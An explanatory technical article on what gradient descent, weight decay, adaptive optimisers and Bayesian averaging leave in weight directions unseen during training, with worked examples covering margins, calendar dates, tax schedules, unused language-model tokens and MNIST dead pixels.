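Which norm applies depends partly on the training procedure. *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Vardi and Kempe, 2025) studies a family of procedures that each favour a large margin relative to a particular norm of the weights. For gradient descent, this is the Euclidean norm. For coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, it is the sum of absolute weights. For sign descent, which uses only the sign of each entry of the gradient and is closely related to the optimiser Adam, it is the largest absolute weight.

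When several classifiers achieve the largest margin, knowing the norm is not enough to predict the weights. Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026) meet the same difficulty in *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent*, where the norm is the largest singular value of a matrix. This norm corresponds to an idealised version of Muon, an optimiser for large neural networks. The margin problem did not determine which classifier training would reach, so they had to analyse how each example's influence changes from step to step.

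### Constant features and the offset

How a constant feature and the offset divide their shared work depends on whether the penalty covers the offset.

If it doesn't, the offset does everything. For a maximum-margin classifier, the dual form then has the additional condition Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0. A feature that always equals k gets the weight

Σ αᵢ yᵢ k = k Σ αᵢ yᵢ = 0.

Some programs implement the offset as an extra feature that is always 1 and penalise its weight like any other. The offset and a feature that is always 1 in training are then like the two thermometers, and they get equal weights. If fitting the data requires a constant contribution of −2, the offset and the feature's weight are each −1. On a new input where the feature is 0, the contribution changes to −1, whereas with an unpenalised offset it stays at −2.

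A feature that always equals k contributes k²/(1 + k²) of the total, so its share depends on the units. The constant table-top height from earlier would contribute 99.98% of the total if recorded as 70 centimetres, but only 33% if recorded as 0.7 metres.

### What a kernel changes

Kernel methods extend linear classifiers to curved boundaries. A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are. It equals the dot product φ(x)·φ(x′), where φ turns each input into a new and usually much longer list of features. The classifier is linear in these features. Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008) point out in *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning* that this allows large classes of functions while keeping the convenience of working in a linear space.

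The representer theorem is what makes the method practical. The list φ(x) may be infinitely long, but the solution is a combination of the φ(xᵢ), so the score of a new input is

Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b,

where b is the offset. A program needs to find only one coefficient per training example, plus b.

With a kernel, the splitting proof still holds, but the training span consists of linear combinations of the φ(xᵢ). The effect on an original input feature depends on the kernel. The kernel (1 + x·x′)² on two inputs has six new features: 1, √2x₁, √2x₂, x₁², x₂² and √2x₁x₂. If x₂ is zero throughout training, the three that contain x₂ are zero too and get zero weight, so x₂ has no influence on the classifier.

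With the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2), the outcome is different. Take three training points in a row: (−1, 0) with label −, (1, 0) with label + and (3, 0) with label −. No straight boundary separates them, but the maximum-margin classifier with this kernel and an unpenalised offset does. Its score at (1, x₂) is about

1.41 exp(−x₂²/2) − 0.41.

The score is 1 at (1, 0), as it should be for a support vector, and −0.22 at (1, 2). Between these points, the predicted class changes from + to − at x₂ ≈ 1.58, even though x₂ was zero in every training example.

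The weights still have no component outside the span of the mapped training points in the kernel's feature space. But the Gaussian kernel gives every φ(x) a length of 1, since k(x, x) = 1. As x₂ grows, φ(x) turns away from that span, so its component inside the span shrinks. Far from the training data, that component is almost zero, and the offset alone determines the class.

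## What gradient training leaves in those directions

Most training programs start from initial weights and improve them step by step with gradient descent or one of its variants, rather than solving the hard-margin or minimum-norm problem directly. The final weights' component in an unseen direction therefore depends on the initial weights, the amount of weight decay and the kind of step, and it is often not zero.

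### Plain gradient descent never moves the unseen part

The loss on a training example depends on the weights only through the score w·xᵢ, so the gradient of that loss is a multiple of xᵢ. Adding up the examples gives

gradient = r₁x₁ + r₂x₂ + … + rₙxₙ,

where rᵢ is the rate at which the loss on example i changes with its score. For squared loss, rᵢ is proportional to the current error. For the logistic loss, it is −yᵢ times the probability that the classifier currently gives to the wrong class.

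An unseen direction u is at right angles to every xᵢ, so u·gradient = 0 and gradient steps leave u·w unchanged, however many are taken. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* that this argument covers any method that only combines gradients and earlier weight vectors. This includes stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few random examples per step, and momentum, which carries over part of the previous step.

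With squared loss, the part of the weights inside the training span moves until it fits the data. Only one vector in the span does so exactly, and that is the minimum-norm solution. The end point is therefore

final weights = minimum-norm solution + unseen part of the initial weights.

In the running example, the training points are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). If the weights start at (0.2, 1) and the step size is 0.5, the first weight goes from 0.2 to 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and on towards 1, while the second stays at 1. The resulting classifier, (1, 1), labels the new input (0, 1) as +. Starting from (0.2, −1) leads to (1, −1), which labels the same input as −. Both classifiers fit the training data perfectly. Training reaches the minimum-norm solution, (1, 0), only if the second weight starts at 0, as it does when all weights start at 0.

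When the unseen direction combines several features, the individual weights can still change. Suppose two thermometers always agree, the single training input is (1, 1) with target 1, and the initial weights are (0.5, −0.1). Gradient descent adds 0.3 to each weight and stops at (0.8, 0.2). The sum of the weights rises from 0.4 to 1, but their difference, which training didn't test, stays at 0.6.

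### With the logistic loss, the rest of the weights grow slowly

With the logistic loss on separable data, the weights never settle, because larger scores always reduce the loss a little further. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2018), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that after t steps

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the hard-margin solution and ρ(t) is everything else. For almost all data sets ρ(t) stays bounded, and for the exceptions it grows no faster than log log t. Dividing w(t) by its length therefore gives a direction that approaches the maximum-margin direction, from any starting point, as long as the steps are small enough. The theorem also covers other losses that fall off exponentially as scores grow.

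Scores grow only logarithmically because the gradient shrinks as they rise. An example with a score of s on the correct side contributes roughly e⁻ˢ to the gradient, so raising its score from s to s + 1 takes about eˢ steps. This exponential decay is also why the limit has the largest margin. An example with a score of 10 contributes about 150 times as much as one with a score of 15, so late in training nearly all the movement comes from the examples with the lowest scores. The direction of the weights becomes a positive combination of these examples, which is the dual form of the maximum-margin solution.

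The unseen part of the initial weights belongs to ρ(t) and stays constant. In the running example, ŵ is (1, 0), and with a step size of 1 on the summed loss, the first weight is about 14.5 after a million steps. A second weight that started at 1 is still 1, about 7% of the length of the weight vector. Its share would fall below 1% only after around 10⁴³ steps. The share falls faster when the margin is small, because ŵ is then longer. If the two points were at (0.2, 0) and (−0.2, 0), ŵ would have length 5 and the second weight would be about 1.8% of the vector's length after a million steps.

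The second weight can still decide a prediction with a share of 7%. The input (0.05, −1) gets a score of 0.05 × 14.5 − 1, or about −0.3, so the classifier labels it −. The label changes to + when the first weight passes 20, after roughly 240 million steps. The label of the input (0, 1) never changes, because its first feature is zero and its score stays at 1 however long training continues. If the second weight had started at −1, that score would be −1. Predictions on such inputs therefore depend on the starting point, even though the direction of the weights does not in the limit.

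Soudry and colleagues also show how slowly this happens in a neural network. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, or passes through the data. The length of its last layer's weights was 13.6 after 50 epochs and 27.5 after 4,000, so 80 times as much training roughly doubled it. Between epochs 200 and 4,000, the error on held-out images still fell from 11.1% to 8.9%, but the loss on those images rose from 0.77 to 1.18 because longer weights make the network's remaining wrong predictions more confident.

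Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, proves that the weights roughly align with the maximum-margin direction much earlier in training than Soudry and colleagues' rate suggests. This fast phase reduces the error only to a moderate level that depends on the margin, and further progress is slow.

Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, study how fast ρ(t) settles. Under their assumptions, its distance from its final value shrinks like a power of t, whereas the direction of the weights converges only like 1/log t. They attribute a delay in test accuracy to this mismatch. In their model the best boundary passes through the origin, but the classifier also learns an offset, which settles at a nonzero value if one class has more support vectors than the other.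 The classifier gets every training example right long before its weights have grown enough to make the offset unimportant, so test accuracy lags behind training accuracy. The influence of an untouched initial weight shrinks in the same way, because the weight stays fixed while the others grow.

### When the margin solution is zero but the trained weight is not

If a feature is never active in training and its weight starts at zero, the weight stays at zero throughout training. A feature that was active but not needed for the margin has a maximum-margin weight of zero, but gradient descent usually gives it a non-zero weight that becomes negligible only relative to the other weights.

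We can add the point (1, 1) to the running example with label +, which is correct because the true rule, with weights (1, 2), gives it a score of 3. The maximum-margin solution stays at (1, 0), because these weights already give the new point a score of exactly 1. The new point is as close to the boundary as the two old ones, but its coefficient in the dual form is zero.

Gradient flow, the idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, is easy to follow here. (Its t stands for the number of steps times the step size.) Use the summed exponential loss, which behaves like the logistic loss once the scores are large:

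loss = 2e^(−w₁) + e^(−w₁−w₂).

The two weights then change at the rates

dw₁/dt = 2e^(−w₁) + e^(−w₁−w₂) and dw₂/dt = e^(−w₁−w₂).

Dividing one rate by the other removes t. Starting from zero, the solution is

w₁ = w₂ + 2(e^(w₂) − 1).

Once the weights are large, w₂ is therefore close to log(w₁/2). Since w₁ grows like log t, w₂ grows like log log t. Solving for the time as well gives these values:

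| t | w₁ | w₂ | w₂/w₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 7.73 | 1.42 | 0.18 |
| 10⁶ | 14.58 | 1.99 | 0.14 |
| 10¹² | 28.36 | 2.63 | 0.09 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 231 | 4.74 | 0.02 |

At t = 10⁶ the trained classifier gives (0, 1) a score of 1.99 and correctly labels it +. The maximum-margin classifier gives it a score of 0, so it assigns no label. The trained classifier's direction approaches (1, 0), but its score on (0, 1) grows without limit. A hard-margin solver and gradient descent would therefore give different results on this input at every finite time, although by the theorem their directions have the same limit.

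This is one of the exceptional data sets in Soudry and colleagues' theorem, and they give a recipe for them. Take the examples that lie on the margin but have a coefficient of zero, remove the part of each that lies in the span of the examples with non-zero coefficients, and solve the hard-margin problem again for what remains. Here (1, 1) becomes (0, 1), whose hard-margin solution is (0, 1), so

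w(t) = (1, 0) log t + (0, 1) log log t + a bounded remainder.

The case is exceptional because the new point lies exactly on the margin. Moving it a little changes the long-run growth of the second weight, but matters much less at realistic training times:

| Added point, label + | Maximum-margin w₂ | w₂ at t = 10⁶ | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 1) | 0.1 | 2.7 | Grows like 0.1 log t |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2.0 | Grows like log log t |
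| (1.1, 1) | 0 | 1.5 | Levels off near 1.7 |
| (5, 1) | 0 | 0.06 | Stays at 0.06 |

All four classifiers label (0, 1) correctly. Even the easy point (5, 1) affects the weights, because it contributes to the gradient early in training, before its score is high.

Gradient training can also give a feature more weight when it appears more often, even if the maximum-margin weight does not change. The previous section added a thousand examples at (5, 1) with label + and a thousand at (−5, −1) with label −, and the maximum-margin weight on the second feature was still zero. Gradient flow from zero raises that weight to about 0.41, compared with 0.06 for a single such example.

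### Weight decay removes the unseen part, given enough steps

Weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − γλ at each step, where γ is the step size (also called the learning rate) and λ is the strength of the decay. Inside the training span, the loss pushes back when decay makes the fit worse. In an unseen direction nothing pushes back, so after T steps the initial part has shrunk to

(1 − γλ)ᵀ ≈ e^(−γλT)

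of its original size. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.01, about 90% of it is left after 10,000 steps, 37% after 100,000 and 0.005% after a million. Short training runs therefore leave most of it in place. If the learning rate changes during training, the sum of all the step sizes takes the place of γT, so lowering the rate towards the end also slows the decay.

In *The Geometry of Grokking*, Musat (2025) shows the two stages clearly in a small example. A model with two weights, starting at (−1, 1), learns to add two numbers from a single training example, 1 + 1 = 2. The weights quickly reach about (0, 2), which fits the example but is the wrong rule for addition, and then drift slowly to about (1, 1), the right rule. The training loss is very low after about 10 steps, but the test loss takes a few hundred.

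The initial weights (−1, 1) lie entirely in the unseen direction, since their score on the input (1, 1) is zero. Fitting the example adds (1, 1) to them, and decay then removes the (−1, 1). In Musat's set-up, stronger decay speeds up this removal but worsens the final fit. With λ = 0.2, each weight ends near 0.91 instead of 1. With λ = 0.01, each ends near 0.995, but the unseen part takes 20 times as long to fade.

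Musat proposes this as a model of grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and starts to do well on new data only much later. He proves that, for networks whose outputs depend smoothly on their weights, training after a perfect fit amounts to shrinking the weights while keeping the fit, in the limit of very weak decay. Shrinking the weights gives the right answer for addition because the correct rule, (1, 1), lies in the training span. In the running example the correct rule is (1, 2), and decay moves the second weight towards 0 even if it starts at 2.

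### Adaptive optimisers can put weight into unseen directions

Adaptive optimisers such as Adam, AdaGrad and RMSProp divide each weight's step by a running measure of how large its gradients have been, so a weight with small gradients moves about as far as one with large gradients. Sign descent, a simplified version, uses only the sign of each gradient entry.

The argument that the unseen part of the weights never moves does not hold for sign descent. With a single training input (2, 1), target 1 and weights starting at zero, the gradient is always a multiple of (2, 1), so gradient descent moves along (2, 1) and stops at (0.4, 0.2). Sign descent moves along (1, 1) instead and stops at (1/3, 1/3). The sign descent weights minus the gradient descent weights are about (−0.07, 0.13), which lies in the unseen direction. On the new input (1, −2), the gradient descent weights give a score of 0,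 and the sign descent weights give −1/3.

Wilson and colleagues prove a general version for squared loss. The vector Xᵀy is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. If some multiple of the vector of its entries' signs fits the data exactly, AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam all converge to that multiple when they start from zero. For the input (2, 1), this again gives (1/3, 1/3).

Never-active features are an exception. Their gradient is zero at every step, and dividing zero by a small positive number still gives zero, so without weight decay their weights stay at their initial values. The previous section showed that minimising the largest absolute weight allows any second weight between −1 and 1 in the running example. Sign descent from zero leaves this weight at 0 because its gradient is always zero. If two features are always equal, their weights also keep their initial difference,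 since identical gradients produce identical steps.

#### An early dispute about which optimiser generalises better

Wilson and colleagues used their result to build a data set on which adaptive methods fail. Each example has these features:

- One feature equal to the label, +1 or −1.
- Two features that are always 1.
- Some features that belong to this example alone: one if the label is +, five if it is −. They equal 1 for this example and 0 for all others.

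The first feature alone is enough to classify the examples. But weights of equal size on every feature, with signs taken from Xᵀy, also fit the training data. A positive example then scores 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 times that size, and a negative one scores −1 + 2 − 5 = −4 times that size. Adaptive methods therefore converge to weights of ±1/4.

A new example has its own private features, which were never active in training and so have zero weight. Only the first three features affect the score, which is 3/4 for a positive example and 1/4 for a negative one. Both scores are above zero, so the classifier labels every new example +. Gradient descent does better because the first feature is consistent across examples. With six positive and four negative training examples, for instance, the minimum-norm solution puts a weight of 0.76 on the first feature and 0.09 on each constant one. New positive examples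 then score 0.93 and new negative ones −0.58, so both are labeled correctly.

*Dissecting Adam* (2017) attributes the problem to Adam's use of the gradient's sign. The paper describes an optimiser that adapts its step for each weight but takes the same first step as gradient descent, and Wilson and colleagues' construction doesn't apply to it.

Shah, Kyrillidis and Sanghavi (2019), in *Minimum weight norm models do not always generalize well for over-parameterized problems*, reversed the outcome by shrinking the labels, and with them the informative first feature, from ±1 to ±1/32, while leaving the other features alone. With ten training examples, gradient descent then classified 63% of new examples correctly, Adam 91% and a variant of AdaGrad 100%. The minimum-norm solution does worse because using a small feature requires a large weight, which increases the norm.

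The AdaGrad variant divides by the square of the accumulated squared gradients, rather than by their square root as ordinary AdaGrad does. Features with the smallest gradients therefore get the largest steps, which suits a problem where the informative feature is tiny. Adam's advantage was also less stable than the headline case suggests. With 100 training examples and labels of ±1/16, gradient descent scored 83% and Adam 76%.

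On each data set, the optimiser that does better is the one that tends towards weights suited to the scale of the informative feature, so neither data set shows that one kind of optimiser is better in general.

#### Later results on optimisers and norms

Later work is mostly about which solution each optimiser tends towards. Soudry and colleagues had already found that, on a small data set with one feature scaled up by 20, gradient descent converged to the Euclidean maximum-margin direction but Adam did not, even after two million epochs. Besides the methods in the previous section, Bao's survey lists AdamW (a version of Adam with a separate decay step) and mirror descent among those typically biased towards the largest margin relative to some other norm.

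For an unseen direction that mixes several features, the optimiser matters as much as the data. When training starts from zero, one can assume that the learned weights have no component along that direction only if the method was plain gradient descent or a close variant.

### Neural networks and dates from unseen centuries

Most networks trained today use Adam or AdamW, so it helps to know exactly which settings leave a never-active feature alone. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Spec2Weights*, prove a result for neural networks, where each input feature has a whole column of first-layer weights, one for each unit it feeds into. If the feature is zero in every training example, its column ends at

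c × (initial column),

where the number c depends only on the optimiser settings and the number of steps. Without weight decay, c is 1. More data of the same kind does not change the column.

The result covers stochastic gradient descent with or without momentum and decay, Adam without decay, and AdamW. It assumes exact arithmetic, optimiser averages that start at zero and a learning-rate schedule that doesn't depend on the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues exclude two combinations:

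Some programs apply weight decay by adding λ times the weight to the gradient before Adam rescales it. For a feature that is never active in training, this term is the whole gradient, and Adam scales it up to a normal step. Each weight then moves towards zero by about the learning rate per step, whatever the weight's size. With a learning rate of 0.001, a weight of 1 is close to zero after about a thousand steps, whereas AdamW with a decay of 0.01 would leave 99% of it. The feature's weight column still contains no information from the data, but it no longer ends at a fixed multiple of its initial value.

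When weight decay is included in the gradient, clipping scales down the decay term along with the rest of the gradient whenever its norm exceeds the threshold. How often this happens depends on the training examples, so the data influence how fast the column shrinks.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the consequences on a network that works out the day of the week from a date. They trained it on dates from 1900 to 2099 and tested it on the other dates from 1600 to 2399. The inputs were one-hot, meaning each possible value has its own feature, equal to 1 for that value and 0 otherwise, so the features for the unseen centuries were always 0 in training.

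They chose the learning rate, network width and weight decay by accuracy on held-out dates from the training period, where the best settings reached 100%. On the unseen centuries, three training runs scored 6.7%, 7.2% and 15.4%, while guessing would score 14.3%. Weight decay could not have shrunk the random initial columns much. Even with the highest learning rate they tried, 0.003, a decay of 0.01 and a cosine schedule falling to zero over 30,000 steps, the columns would keep about 64% of their initial size.

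The frozen columns alone don't seem to explain the poor results. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this by replacing the one-hot century features with a single number for the century, which is active throughout training and whose weights do move. The three runs did even worse, scoring 0.6%, 1.2% and 2.9%.

The frozen columns are therefore only part of the problem. Dates from 1900–2099 don't determine how the calendar works in other centuries, since many rules agree on those dates and differ elsewhere. With one-hot inputs, the network's output for a new century depends on the random initial columns. If the century is given as a single number instead, the network extends the pattern it found in the two values it saw, and that pattern is wrong. A network that shifts a whole century by the wrong number of days gets every date in it wrong, which probably explains the scores far below chance.

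The architecture can compute the rule. A language model wrote weights for the same network from a description of the calendar, without training data. One constant, which came from the model's memory, was wrong and put every date off by one day. After that constant was fixed, the network was correct on every date from 1600 to 2399.

### Words that a language model never saw

Tokens (words or pieces of words) that never occur in a large language model's training text are a natural example of never-active features. The model looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token it reads. This lookup is the same as multiplying a one-hot input by a weight matrix, so the input feature for an unseen token is zero throughout training. The token's embedding should therefore stay at its initial value, apart from weight decay.

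Such tokens exist because developers usually build the vocabulary before training the model, often from different text. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) found severely under-trained tokens in every language model it tested, typically between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. They were most common in models that reused a large vocabulary from elsewhere but were trained on different data. They could be found reliably from the embedding weights alone, with some allowance for the model's architecture. These tokens waste computation and can help users get around a model's safeguards.

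OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss seems to have a group of this kind. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* identifies about 936 tokens with unusually short embeddings, whose lengths cluster around 2. They make up about 0.5% of the 201,088-token vocabulary listed in OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card. The article concludes that these tokens probably never occurred in training and that weight decay shrank their embeddings.

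A comment under the article pointed out that this explanation requires weight decay that is separate from the gradient, and separate input and output weights. Some models use the same matrix for both. In those models, a token that never occurs still gets a gradient from the output side, because training lowers its predicted probability, as it did for the "horse" class in the earlier example.

A reader on Hacker News raised the other objection, that developers often exempt embeddings from weight decay. The small embeddings might then still have their initial values, while training made the others longer. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' result, c would be 1 in that case and less than 1 if weight decay had shrunk them. We cannot tell from the lengths which happened without knowing how OpenAI set the initial weights.

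## Judging whether a zero weight will cost accuracy

A zero weight on an unseen direction reduces accuracy only if inputs vary along that direction once the model is in use and the true rule depends on it. Suppose none of the patients in a hospital's training data took a certain drug, so the model gives the drug zero weight. If no later patient takes the drug, or if it has no effect on the outcome, the zero weight does not reduce accuracy.

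The exposure of incoming inputs can be measured without labels, and it shows whether they vary along the direction. New labelled examples or outside knowledge are needed to tell whether the true rule depends on that direction, because the training data are consistent with either possibility.

### The cost in squared error

Suppose a regression problem has one feature that was never active in training, and the model's other weights are correct. (The minimum-norm solution matches the true rule inside the training span if the targets contain no errors.) Suppose also that the feature's true weight is a, and that its values have mean zero and variance s² when the model is used. A model that gives the feature weight w is off by (w − a) times the feature's value, so its average squared error is (w − a)²s².

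| Weight on the feature | Average cost | With a = 2 and s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | a²s² | 4 |
| A retained weight r | (a − r)²s² | 1 if r = 1, but 9 if r = −1 |
| Random, with mean zero and variance σ² | (a² + σ²)s² | 5 if σ = 1 |

A retained weight helps only if it is closer to the true weight a than zero is, which means it lies between 0 and 2a. If the true weight is 2, a retained weight of 5 does as much harm as one of −1, because both are off by 3.

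For a random weight r, the average of (a − r)² is a² − 2a(average of r) + (average of r²). The middle term is zero because r averages zero, which leaves a² + σ². With Gaussian draws and the numbers in the table, nearly half the draws do better than a zero weight, because half have the right sign and few of those exceed 4. The positive draws have an average squared error of about 1.8, but the negative ones average about 8.2. Averaging the predictions of ten models with independent random weights divides σ² by ten and lowers the average squared error to 4.1, which is still above the 4 from a zero weight.

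If the feature's mean in use isn't zero, its average squared value replaces s². The average squared error can be small even when the error on a few inputs is large. For example, a word that occurs in one document in 10,000 has an average squared value of 1/10,000. A missing weight of 2 then adds only 0.0004 to the average squared error, although the score of every document with that word is off by 2.

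The same calculation works for unseen directions that combine several features. Suppose two thermometers always agreed in training, and the correct rule uses only the first. The minimum-norm solution averages the two readings, so if they differ by 2 degrees after training, it is off by 1 degree. If the correct rule is the average, the minimum-norm solution makes no error however much the readings differ.

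Directions that varied only a little in training can also add error if they vary more at test time. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (2024) reports simulations of minimum-norm regression in which the test inputs varied 5, 25 or 100 times as much as the training inputs in these directions. The extra test error grew with the size of the shift, but for every shift it fell roughly in proportion to 1/n as the number of training examples n increased. More examples of the same kind would not reduce the error from a feature that was never active in training.

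All of this assumes covariate shift, where the inputs change but the rule linking them to outputs doesn't. If the rule also changes, that adds further error. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (2024) derives a bound for the minimum-norm solution that includes this error as a separate term.

### The cost in wrong labels

A classifier's scores can be far off while its labels are right. In the running example, the learned weights are (1, 0) and the true ones are (1, 2). For the inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the true scores are 3 and −3, and the classifier gives 1 and −1, so it gets both labels right. For the inputs (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the true scores are −1 and 1, but the classifier again gives 1 and −1, so it gets both labels wrong. The squared error is 4 for all four inputs. Accuracy therefore depends on how the new feature varies with the old one.

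A useful middle case is a round Gaussian distribution, in which the features are independent, have mean zero and vary equally. Let θ be the angle between the learned weights and the true ones. The two decision boundaries cross at the same angle, and the classifier is wrong in the two opposite wedges between them. Together the wedges take up 2θ of the full circle of 2π, so

accuracy = 1 − θ/π.

(This also holds with more than two features, because only the part of the input in the plane of the two weight vectors affects the two scores.)

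For the true rule (1, 2) the angle is 63.4° and the zero weight gives an accuracy of about 65%. For a milder rule, (2, 1), which gives the same training labels, the angle is 26.6° and the accuracy about 85%. The table also shows what happens if the second weight is 1 or −1 instead:

| True rule | Learned (1, 0) | Learned (1, 1) | Learned (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 64.8% | 89.8% | 39.8% |
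| (2, 1) | 85.2% | 89.8% | 60.2% |

The range of weights that improves accuracy differs from the range that reduces squared error. With the rule (1, 2), any positive second weight improves accuracy. Even a weight of 100 gives 85.6%, although its squared error is very large. With the rule (2, 1), only second weights between 0 and 4/3 give better accuracy than a zero weight.

Setting the weight to 1 or −1 by a coin toss gives an average accuracy of 64.8% for the rule (1, 2), exactly the same as a weight of zero. For the rule (2, 1), it gives 75.0%, ten points lower than with a weight of zero. In this setting, a weight that is equally likely to be r or −r is never more accurate on average than a weight of zero.

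Random weights reduce accuracy more when there are many irrelevant features. Suppose the true rule uses only the first feature, and a hundred other features were never active in training and don't affect the label. If those hundred features have zero weight, accuracy is 100%. If each instead has a random weight with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the first feature's weight is 1, the random part of the weight vector is about as long as the useful part. The angle between the learned and true weight vectors is then about 45°, and accuracy falls to about 75%.

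The spread of the new feature also affects accuracy. If its standard deviation in use is s times that of the first feature, the accuracy of (1, 0) under the rule (1, 2) is 1 − arctan(2s)/π. This is 94% for s = 0.1 and 52% for s = 10.

If the true weight can be bounded, it is also possible to tell which labels are safe. Suppose the true second weight is between −2 and 2 and the first weight is correct. The zero can then change an input's label only if twice the size of the second feature exceeds the size of the score. The label of (3, 1) is safe because its score is 3, but the label of (1, 1), whose score is 1, could be wrong. For round Gaussian inputs, about 70% of labels are at risk. If the true weight is in fact 2, half of those are wrong, which gives the 35% error rate.

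### Why any choice of weight is a guess

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a limit that applies to every learner, however it is trained. Suppose two rules give the same output for every input up to some threshold, but their slopes differ by d beyond a point K above that threshold.

1. A learner that sees only inputs below the limit gets the same examples under both rules, so it makes the same predictions under both.
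2. At an input x above K, the correct outputs under the two rules are |d|(x − K) apart.
3. Any prediction is at least half that distance from one of them, so for at least one rule the error is at least ½|d|(x − K).

The bound grows without limit as x increases. A learner that makes random choices is subject to the same bound on its average error.

The 2024 US income tax illustrates this. For a single filer, the rate on additional income rises from 35% to 37% at a gross income of about $624,000. Examples with incomes up to $500,000 are consistent with both this schedule and one that stays at 35%. At $1.5 million, the two schedules differ by 2% of $876,000, or $17,520. The prediction there of a model trained on those examples must therefore be off by at least $8,760 under one of the schedules.

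Bhattacharjee and colleagues also examined nine neural networks trained with untuned settings on incomes up to $500,000. All nine underestimated the tax on higher incomes, with a mean error of $30,800. The theorem doesn't predict the direction of the error. Missing data do not explain all of the error, because for single filers the networks had learned a rate of 30–34% at the top of the training range, where the rate in the examples was 35%.

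Most of the networks also had hidden units, or intermediate features, that were off for every training income and switched on between $500,000 and $2 million. Once a unit is off for every training example, the data no longer affect it. These units changed the networks' tax rates by between −4.7 and +8 percentage points. By contrast, when a language model wrote a network's weights from its knowledge of the tax schedule, without any examples, the result was within $1.90 of the correct tax on every income up to $2 million.

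The same argument applies to a weight in an unseen direction. The rules (1, 2) and (1, −2) both fit the running example. Any second weight gives an error of at least 4s² under one of these rules, and a weight of zero gives exactly 4s² under both. Zero therefore has the smallest worst-case error, and also the smallest average error if the two rules are equally likely.

This case for zero depends on having no reason to expect one sign over the other. If an expert knows that the true weight is between 1 and 3, a weight of 2 gives a squared error of at most s², while a weight of zero could give 9s². The weight that minimizes expected squared error is the average of the plausible values, which is zero only if they balance around zero. Setting the weight to zero therefore relies on an assumption about the rule that was not learned from the data.

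Another option is to keep the whole range of plausible weights and report the uncertainty. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives the example of a feature that barely varied in training, so its effect is almost indistinguishable from the offset. After training, a Bayesian model still allows both low and high weights for that feature. Izmailov and colleagues show that in a linear model, if the plausible weights are centred on zero, keeping the whole range gives the same average prediction as a zero weight, but with more uncertainty.

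Suppose the first weight is 1 and the plausible values of the second weight follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The input (3, 0.1) then has a mean score of 3 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so its label is almost certainly +. The input (1, 3) has a mean score of 1 with a standard deviation of 6, so the probability of + is about 57%. A classifier that fixes the second weight at zero labels both inputs +, and its labels don't reflect this difference in certainty.

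### Pixels that are always black

Zero is a good guess for the weights on pixels at the edge of an image. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are black in every image. Noise may make them brighter when the classifier is used, but their brightness is still unrelated to which digit the image shows.

Izmailov and colleagues compared two ways of training neural networks on such images. Both start with a prior, a distribution of plausible weights centred on zero. Penalised training looks for the single most probable set of weights given the prior and the data. Bayesian averaging draws many sets of weights according to that probability and averages their predictions.

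Each network in the Bayesian average has random first-layer weights on these dead pixels, by their lemma on never-active features. The most probable value for each of these weights is zero, which is its value in the penalised solution. If a dead pixel lights up, the penalised network ignores it, while each network in the average multiplies it by random weights.

In a linear model, these random contributions would average out. But most neural networks contain steps such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If a pixel has the value 2 and two sampled networks give it weights of 1 and −1, the contributions are 2 and −2, which average to zero. After ReLU they are 2 and 0, so averaging leaves an error of 1.

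For a fully connected network, in which every pixel has its own weights, the accuracies were:

| MNIST test images | Penalised training | Bayesian averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 43.2% |
| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 22.3% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.1% |
| Added stripe | 34.1% | 34.8% |

A more direct test of the explanation added noise only along chosen directions. With noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least, the penalised network was very robust but the Bayesian average was not. With noise along the 50 directions in which the images varied most, the two were about equally robust.

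Dead pixels probably account for only part of the damage. Izmailov and colleagues also tried mean-field variational inference, an approximation to Bayesian averaging that treats the weights as independent. It leaves the weights on dead pixels random, but it can't reproduce the random combinations of weights that arise when several active pixels are tied together. Its accuracy under Gaussian noise was 62.5%, closer to the penalised network's 70.6% than to the Bayesian average's 43.2%. This suggests the combinations did more harm than the dead pixels, although the two Bayesian methods also differ in other ways.

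The most striking gap was on CIFAR-10 photos at the strongest level of pixelation, where a Bayesian average of larger networks scored 44% and penalised training scored 69%. On unchanged photos, the Bayesian average scored more than five percentage points higher than penalised training.

The dead-pixel lemma does not explain this result, because the networks were convolutional. They apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so no weight belongs to one pixel. Izmailov and colleagues prove a related result for small image patches. If every patch in the training images obeys the same linear relation, the weights keep their prior distribution in the corresponding direction. Consistent with this, convolutional Bayesian networks performed well on shifted digits, which contain much the same patches as the originals, and badly on digits with Gaussian noise, which breaks the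 relations between neighbouring pixels. But the experiments don't show how much of the 25-point gap on pixelated photos comes from untested directions. Priors that shrink the weights in those directions reduced the accuracy lost to noise but did not remove every gap.

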